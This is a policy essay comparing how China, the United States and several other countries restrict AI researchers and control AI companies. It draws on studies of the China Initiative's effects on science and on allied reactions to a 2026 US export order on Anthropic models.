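On September 28, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips abroad. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the measure was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to the families of everyone under restriction. Beijing reportedly planned to add more people over time. The sources were again anonymous, and the published rules do not require researchers' families to seek approval.

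If the report is accurate, it suggests that officials want to stop talented people from emigrating, as well as from talking at conferences. An executive's child probably knows nothing about training AI models, so keeping the child in China does not directly prevent a leak, but it does make the executive more likely to come home. Bloomberg's sources connected the officials' worries with Meta's purchase of Manus, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

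The Chinese measures therefore fit the external-threat explanation fairly well. They focus on people whose knowledge the United States might want, and they tightened after an American company bought a Chinese team. But they also tightened as Chinese AI became more valuable. A government has more reason to guard its researchers once foreign companies want to hire them, even if its rival is no more hostile than before.

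### The China Initiative

The United States had acted on a similar fear about China. In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a program to stop what it called Chinese economic espionage. In many of its academic cases, prosecutors accused scientists not of spying but of failing to report Chinese jobs or funding when they applied for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the government had openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against some two dozen.

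One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Agents arrested him in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The Justice Department stopped using the program's name in February 2022, after a review concluded that it had created a harmful impression of bias but found no evidence that prejudice had motivated the prosecutors.

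The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, began its own inquiry in 2018. By July 2021 the inquiry had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. The editorial *Pandora's Box* reports that in 2024 the agency's director, Monica Bertagnolli, acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

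A perceived foreign threat clearly led to these measures, but they were poorly aimed at it. Grant forms gave investigators an easy way to find Chinese ties, whatever the scientist studied. Undisclosed funding can be a breach of the rules, but it is weak evidence that someone has passed on secrets.

### Visas and the export rule

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to organizations that support military-civil fusion. President Biden kept the ban. CSET researchers estimated in 2021 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese citizens who start graduate programs in science and engineering each year. Because the ban depends partly on which university a student attended, it can exclude someone who has never done military work. MIT Technology Review (2024) cites news reports of border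 officers questioning Chinese graduate students and turning some away.

Later visa policy both tightened and loosened. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August, during trade negotiations, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign engineers, and presented it mainly as protection for American workers. A count of visa restrictions would therefore reflect trade bargaining and labor policy as well as security.

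Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher counts as an export even if the researcher is already in the country. This rule affected Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is most university research meant for open publication. A company that wants a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa to work with controlled technology may need a government license, which gives it a reason to hire someone else. *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares this rule with the new Chinese one, which applies when a person tries to leave the country rather than when they gain access to the technology.

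### How the NIH inquiry affected research

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the harm done by American investigations. It compares 35,140 American life scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China. It follows both groups from 2015 to 2021, treating 2019 as the first year in which the NIH inquiry could have affected publications.

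Their difference-in-differences method compares the change in one group with the change in the other. In the group without Chinese collaborators, average yearly citations fell from 114 before the inquiry to 48 afterward. Most of that fall occurred because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. In the group with Chinese collaborators, the average fell from 384 to 147. If it had fallen by the same proportion as in the other group, it would have been about 161, so the actual average was about 9 percent lower.

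After allowing for ethnicity and earlier productivity, Jia and colleagues estimated that citations to the scientists' work fell by about 10 percent. The number of medical and life-science papers they published fell by only about 2 percent. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether citations fell because the work became worse or because other researchers became less willing to cite it.

Covid-19 is the main rival explanation, since China's long border closures probably hurt researchers with Chinese collaborators more than others. The pandemic may have increased the effect but probably did not create it, because the two groups had moved in parallel before the inquiry and the gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic. The losses were also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money or had more collaboration between the two countries.

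The losses were about the same at universities with publicly reported investigations as at others, which suggests that fear reached far beyond the scientists under suspicion. Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, two of whom had lost NIH funding for several years. Others no longer started projects with Chinese partners, which cut off their access to students, equipment and laboratories. They did not make up for this by working with other countries.

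Research in both countries seems to have suffered. Fields with larger estimated effects grew more slowly in the United States and China than in 48 other countries, and the link was stronger for China, though this is only a correlation across fields. The study also covers medicine and biology, while leading AI research depends much more on private companies than on NIH grants, so the 10 percent figure does not apply directly to it.

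### Fear among Chinese-American scientists

To learn how investigations had affected scientists of Chinese origin, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 of them at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of the scientists who planned to stop applying said they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Of all respondents, 89 percent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

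These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists as a whole. The researchers could not draw a random sample, and they warn that frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. They ran the survey for a group founded in response to Gang Chen's arrest. The respondents also had other reasons for fear. Nearly as many worried about anti-Asian violence (65 percent) as about government investigations (67 percent), and 83 percent had been insulted outside work in the previous year.

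Xie and colleagues measured actual departures, rather than thoughts of leaving, by tracking the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the yearly number of junior scientists returning to China was already four to five times its 2005 to 2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level in most fields. The rise began long before the China Initiative and sped up somewhat afterward.

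This part of the study has no comparison group, so the faster rise could also reflect better jobs in China or hostility during the pandemic years. Returns of junior life scientists slowed, even though the NIH inquiry targeted the life sciences. Jia and colleagues found separate signs that scientists with Chinese collaborators became more likely to leave after 2018, but very few left.

Even a few departures can matter. Song-Chun Zhu, who directed a computer vision center at the University of California, Los Angeles, went back to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. It is unclear how much the China Initiative influenced his decision, and China was offering returning scientists large budgets and high status at the time.

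### Where leading Chinese AI researchers work

In AI, the United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it already had. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) looked at 100 Chinese researchers who worked for American organizations and had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Sheehan called this "honestly quite surprising", since those years included the pandemic, worsening US-China relations and most of the China Initiative.

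The earlier rate was similar. About nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed American doctorates through 2018 stayed for at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.*. The two figures cover different groups and periods, but neither suggests a mass departure.

MIT Technology Review reports that America's share of the world's best AI researchers nonetheless fell from almost three-fifths in 2019 to two-fifths in 2022, while China's rose from about 11 to 28 percent. America's share could fall this much without anyone leaving. If 600 of the world's 1,000 leading researchers worked in America, and another 430 then emerged elsewhere, the American share would drop to 42 percent.

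Much of the change comes from new researchers who start and continue their careers in China. The think tank MacroPolo (2019) estimated that about three-quarters of the 2,800 Chinese researchers with NeurIPS papers over the previous decade were working outside China, and that 85 percent of those abroad were in the United States. By contrast, when Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek papers in 2025, they found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of them had returned to China.

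DeepSeek therefore did not depend mainly on people trained in America, so stricter American visa rules would probably not have prevented its success. However, the minority with American experience may have contributed disproportionately, which a count of authors would not show. American developers depend much more on Chinese talent than DeepSeek does on American training. In 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organizations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to KrASIA.

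### Whether restriction protects a lead

Supporters of restricting researchers argue that a country ahead in AI can stay ahead longer if its rivals do not get its know-how. Some leaks are real. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying files on the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese start-ups, and a jury later convicted him. One theft of that kind might help a rival more than hundreds of ordinary published papers. Supporters can also fairly say that a successful restriction leaves no visible evidence, because the leak never happens.

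A travel restriction protects a country's lead only if the country knows something its rivals don't and people are the main way that knowledge could get out. AI meets these conditions only in part. DeepSeek publishes its models and describes many of its methods, and distillation lets Chinese companies learn from American models without anyone crossing a border. Travel restrictions are more useful for protecting experience that nobody has written down, which is probably also what foreign employers most want when they hire researchers.

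The argument is weaker still because China's best models are some months behind the leading American ones, so Chinese researchers have less to give away abroad and more to learn there. Foreign conferences and jobs have long helped China catch up. But Chinese companies may lead in particular areas, such as making models cheap to run, and officials may reasonably want to protect those leads. Officials may also care more about keeping a strong team together than about secrecy.

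Researchers have measured lost collaboration better than the other likely harms. Jia and colleagues used a comparison group and reached a plausible estimate, though for medicine rather than AI. The number of departures from the United States appears small, and the evidence that investigations caused them is weaker than the evidence on collaboration. Weaker recruitment could matter more in the long run, but its causes are harder to separate. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 86 percent of scientists said it had become harder to attract top foreign students. The number of Chinese students in America fell from about 372,000 in the 2019–20 academic year to about 277,000 in 2023–24, but the pandemic and better Chinese universities also contributed.

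Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the leaks that these measures prevented. Convictions are a poor substitute, because they were for leaks that had already happened or for false statements on forms. Security agencies may have better information, but they have not shown that the measures did more good than harm. The public evidence therefore does not show that the China Initiative protected an American lead, but it does give good reason to think that the wider investigations damaged American research.

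Investigations can frighten people into leaving, but exit bans may hold existing teams in place for some years, because a Chinese engineer without a passport cannot easily join an American company. Any loss of talent would come from people whom officials have not yet restricted. Bloomberg's report on families suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving. Nusca reported that Damien Ma of the research center Carnegie China told a Singaporean newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

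No study can yet show the long-term effect of the 2026 rules, which had been in force for less than three months in early December. The effect will be hard to study even later, because Beijing does not publish the names of the people it restricts, and those who leave early may not say why. Researchers could partly test it by comparing how attendance at foreign conferences changed after May 2026 among authors from Alibaba and DeepSeek and among authors from smaller Chinese AI companies. The effect on recruitment will take longer to measure, because it depends on where students now at Chinese universities decide to begin their careers.

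## Comparison across countries that face different threats

China and the United States differ both in their form of government and in the threats they face, so comparing only those two cannot show which difference explains how tightly each controls its AI companies. Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan and South Korea are democracies that face much more immediate dangers than the United States does. If the level of threat alone determined state control, these four would control their AI companies tightly, and Britain and France would control theirs much less.

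### Israel

Israel drafts most of its Jewish citizens at eighteen, men for roughly two and a half years and women for two. The armed forces test them beforehand and send many who are good at mathematics and computing to technology units. The best known, Unit 8200, intercepts communications, so its recruits work on large data systems at an age when most engineers are still students. A much smaller program, Talpiot, sends a few dozen recruits a year to university to study physics, mathematics and computer science, then assigns them to military research for about six more years.

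Veterans leave with technical training, management experience and many contacts, and companies recruit heavily from their old units. A veteran of Unit 8200 co-founded Check Point, an early maker of network security software. The founders of Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed in 2025 to buy for $32 billion, also served in military intelligence.

The state gets no shares in these companies in return for the training and does not choose their products, but it has some narrower powers. Under a 2007 law, companies need a license from the defense ministry to export military technology, including spyware. After the United States blacklisted the spyware maker NSO Group in November 2021, the ministry reportedly cut the number of countries where Israeli firms could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. American pressure explains that decision better than any new danger from Israel's enemies.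 Companies that accept grants from the Israel Innovation Authority, a state agency, need its approval to move the resulting know-how abroad and may have to pay several times the grant. The armed forces can also call up employees who are reservists, as they did with many technology workers after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

Conscription may make closer direction unnecessary in Israel. It gives the army several years of work from people whom other governments would have to hire or compel, and many of them later start companies with knowledge of what the army needs. But the army also relies on foreign companies that Israel cannot direct. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the defense ministry after The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

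### Ukraine

Ukraine has faced the greatest danger of any country in this comparison, yet since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 its government has mostly bought from private drone and AI developers instead of taking them over. In 2023 it set up Brave1, a body that gives grants to defense start-ups, helps them test prototypes and introduces them to military units. The government also let drone makers earn profits of up to 25 percent on state contracts.

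In 2025 Brave1 opened an online market where units choose their own equipment. They earn points by uploading video of confirmed hits on Russian targets and spend the points on drones. Makers of drones that work well at the front can therefore get orders quickly, without officials telling them what to build.

Small companies supply much of the AI in these weapons. Some sell modules that keep a drone flying toward a target its pilot has selected, even after jamming cuts the radio link. The state runs Delta, a system that began as a volunteer project and combines reports from drones, satellites and soldiers on one map. Developers need battlefield footage to train their software, so officials can influence them by deciding who gets it.

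Ukraine's control over people is much tighter. Martial law barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country, though the government exempted those aged 18 to 22 in August 2025. Companies that officials classify as critical can protect some staff from mobilization, so a drone maker that lost this status could lose its engineers to the army. These rules are meant to keep enough soldiers, and they would exist even if Ukraine had no AI industry.

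Ukraine also largely stopped arms exports after the invasion, which left companies dependent on a state that could not afford to buy everything they could make. In 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that limited exports would resume.

The government had the power to go further. In November 2022 it took over shares in five strategic companies, including the aircraft engine maker Motor Sich and the oil producer Ukrnafta. An oil field can keep producing under new managers, but drone makers have to keep changing their designs as Russia changes its jamming, and a seizure might drive away the people who make those changes. The contrast is only suggestive, because the authorities had also arrested the head of Motor Sich on suspicion of helping Russia.

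### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's strictest rules protect its chip industry, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In 2022, Taiwan made stealing "national core key technologies" for a foreign power a crime punishable by five to twelve years in prison. A list from December 2023 named 22 such technologies, including methods for making chips of 14 nanometers or smaller. People who work on them with substantial government funding need approval to travel to China, and this rule can apply for up to three years after they leave the job. Violators can be fined up to NT$10 million, or about $300,000.

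Taiwan's rules resemble China's rules for AI researchers, but Taiwan's concern travel to only one country, cover a published list of technologies and set a time limit. Taiwan's rules have also proved useful against companies from friendly countries. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three engineers with taking secrets about the most advanced chips made by TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking machines.

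A Taiwanese government fund owns about 6 percent of TSMC, but this stake dates from the company's founding in 1987, when the state wanted to create a chip industry. The government also funded a language model, TAIDE, partly to give people an alternative to Chinese chatbots. It built TAIDE on a model from the American company Meta.

In South Korea, companies need approval to export "national core technologies" developed with state money and must report exports of those developed without it. Anyone who leaks one abroad faces at least three years in prison. Employers do much of the controlling, with the state's help. A 2022 law on strategic industries lets companies sign contracts with key engineers that restrict moves to foreign competitors. If a company fears a leak, it can ask the government for an engineer's travel records.

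South Korea guides its AI developers mainly with money. In 2025 it chose five teams, including ones led by Naver, LG and SK Telecom, to compete for public computing power and build a Korean AI model. In January 2026 it dropped Naver's team, partly because the team's model reused a component from China's Alibaba. The government thus influenced how companies built their models, but only companies that had applied for support. North Korea had little to do with the program, which aimed to promote economic growth and reduce reliance on foreign AI. The state uses much less pressure today than it did during the heavy industry drive of the 1970s.

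### Russia

The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, which also develops the chatbot GigaChat. Sberbank led the drafting of Russia's 2019 national AI strategy.

Officials also gained influence over Yandex, the main Russian search and AI company, long before the full-scale war. In 2009 Yandex gave Sberbank a "golden share", a share that could block the sale of a large stake. In 2019, after a lawmaker proposed limiting foreign ownership of major internet companies, Yandex gave similar powers to a new foundation. State-linked companies took control of VK, Russia's largest social media company, in December 2021, less than three months before the invasion. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors for about $5 billion, under wartime rules that required foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least 50%.

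Most of these means of control therefore predate 2022. But Russia had been in conflict with Ukraine and the West since 2014, and only one of the steps at Yandex and VK, the golden share, clearly came before that threat. Fear of opposition at home is another explanation. A 2016 law made large news aggregators responsible for stories from unregistered sources, which gave Yandex a strong reason to show only officially registered media.

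Russia has been more cautious with engineers. A minister estimated in late 2022 that about 100,000 IT workers, a tenth of the total, had left the country and not returned. The government offered the rest draft deferrals, tax breaks and cheap mortgages, and did not impose a general ban on engineers leaving.

### What allied users lost in June 2026

Britain and France are in much less danger of invasion than Taiwan, but their leaders increasingly see dependence on American technology as a threat. The US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 made this fear much more concrete. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that some businesses that had built the models into their daily operations had to stop in the middle of tasks, usually with no remedy under their contracts. A member of the House of Lords said that Washington had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes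 to comply (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

On June 26, the US government let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, but not users in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 became available again worldwide on July 1, while Anthropic was still arranging with the government to give international partners access to Mythos.

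The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost only an offer of access to Anthropic's Mythos. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that ENISA had not confirmed the deal and was still discussing security arrangements with Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute was better placed because it had tested both models before their release. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* notes that the order shut out French and British specialists protecting critical infrastructure but did not cover an American cybercriminal.

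Allied governments had to ask Washington for access, since Anthropic could not grant it. The British government spent a weekend lobbying for an exemption, but a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, citing The Telegraph. In the House of Lords, a minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron used the G7 summit to explore letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced models. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reported that the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in late June, but that its most senior digital official could not get even an informal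 guarantee of future access to American chips or models.

Reiners thinks European fears of an American "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to the reported jailbreak and argues that Washington could put pressure on its allies in ways that do less damage to its own companies. He is probably right about the motive, but Woodward and Rogoyski give a good reason why it may not matter much. The United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signals in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

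Later events did little to reassure the allies. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the US government's request. Anthropic then reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute, and British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

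### How Britain, France and the EU responded

France responded fastest. On June 16, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million of public investment in AI. He said France must not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" able to cut off access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). ICT Business' *France Scraps AI Deal with Palantir in Sovereignty Push* reported that the plan included giving all civil servants an assistant from the French developer Mistral. France's domestic intelligence agency was also dropping the American software company Palantir, after working with it for about a decade.

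Four days is very little time to plan spending on this scale. The money came through France 2030, an existing investment program, and Lecornu spoke just before a large technology fair in Paris. The order may have changed how he explained the plan more than what was in it.

Several European measures that look like responses to the order were under way before it. On June 8 EU governments adopted rules that require every member state to screen foreign investment in AI and other sensitive fields, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council approves new framework on screening foreign direct investments* (2026). Investors will need permission before completing such a deal, which could allow a government to stop a foreign takeover, as Beijing did with Manus. However, all 27 member states already had some form of screening, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).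 The European Commission had already proposed a law to expand data centers and reduce reliance on foreign cloud companies.

On July 30 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centers for training and running models that it had promised in 2025, with up to €10 billion of public money. Four would hold 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each and three would hold 40,000 to 100,000 each, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Together, all seven would hold 220,000 to 600,000 chips. The centers would give European developers more computing power, but American chipmakers support the plan and stand to supply much of the hardware.

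Britain launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. On June 1 a minister told the Lords that the fund was not meant to replace foreign cloud providers or make Britain self-sufficient, according to Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). The government kept to this view after the order. It wanted "leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning that Britain should make things other countries need, especially AI hardware. The government had set aside another £1.1 billion for hardware. One peer instead wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI institute, to train a British model, which he said would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. The minister promised only to look into it.

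The British fund takes small stakes in companies and offers them computing time and faster visas. Its investments in November included Agon, which makes autonomous defense systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). New Business reported that the fund sometimes also gets a right of first refusal in return for access to public supercomputers. These terms give the state a financial interest in start-ups but no general power over what they release. When a peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, the minister replied that Britain would keep relying on each industry's regulators.

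European governments had little to gain from taking control of AI companies. The most capable models come from American companies, and directing Mistral would not bring Fable 5 back. According to TechCentral.ie, Mistral itself runs on Nvidia chips, and both Nvidia and Microsoft have invested in it. Austria tried to reduce the dependence another way, by asking the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*). Europe's fear was of relying on a supplier from an allied country rather than an enemy, and it led mostly to spending.

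### Which explanation fits best

The ratings below are rough judgments of conditions between 2022 and 2026. The last column covers AI and closely related technology companies and their staff.

| Country | Perceived threat | Regime type | Dependence on private expertise | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Very high: wars with Iran and armed groups | Democracy: competitive elections | Medium: the army trains many specialists itself | Medium: export licenses and reserve duty, but companies choose their products |
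| Ukraine | Extreme: Russian invasion | Democracy under martial law: elections postponed | High: start-ups design many of its drones | Medium over companies, which mostly sell by contract; high over staff, who may be unable to leave |
| Taiwan | High: China claims the island and rehearses attacks | Democracy: competitive elections | High: chipmaking know-how sits in private firms | Medium: strict rules on chip secrets and travel, few on AI models |
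| South Korea | High: a nuclear-armed neighbor | Democracy: competitive elections | High: large private groups lead in chips and AI | Medium: export approval and conditions on subsidies |
| Russia | High: at war, with leaders who see the West as hostile | Authoritarian: no real electoral competition | Medium: state-owned Sberbank has its own developers | High: ownership, vetoes and political influence |
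| Britain | Medium: hostile states and reliance on US suppliers | Democracy: competitive elections | High: the state depends on private and foreign models | Low: small stakes and voluntary testing |
| France | Medium: much the same dangers as Britain | Democracy: competitive elections | High: Mistral is private and the leading models are foreign | Low: funding, purchases and investment screening |

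Threat alone poorly explains how much states control AI companies. Ukraine faces a greater danger than Russia but interferes less in who owns and runs its AI companies. Regime type explains that difference better, and China's party committees and small state shareholdings fit the same pattern. The Gulf states are weaker evidence for it. Their authoritarian governments also own much of their AI industry, which Kalash describes them as building with sovereign wealth funds, but oil money is enough to explain this because the funds invest in almost everything.

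Threat still seems to matter among the democracies, since the four in most danger restrict exports or staff more than Britain and France do. But Taiwan and South Korea guard technologies in which they are among the world leaders, possibly for commercial reasons. Britain and France have no comparable lead in AI models to protect. What a country controls may therefore depend as much on its technological strengths as on the threats it faces.

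These seven cases cannot settle whether regime type or threat better explains state control. Russia is the only authoritarian country among them, and it is also at war, so only the measures it took before the fighting can help separate the two effects. The result also depends on the ratings. If Ukraine's limits on travel and exports counted as high control over its companies, Russia and Ukraine would both rate high, and war would explain the table about as well as regime type does.
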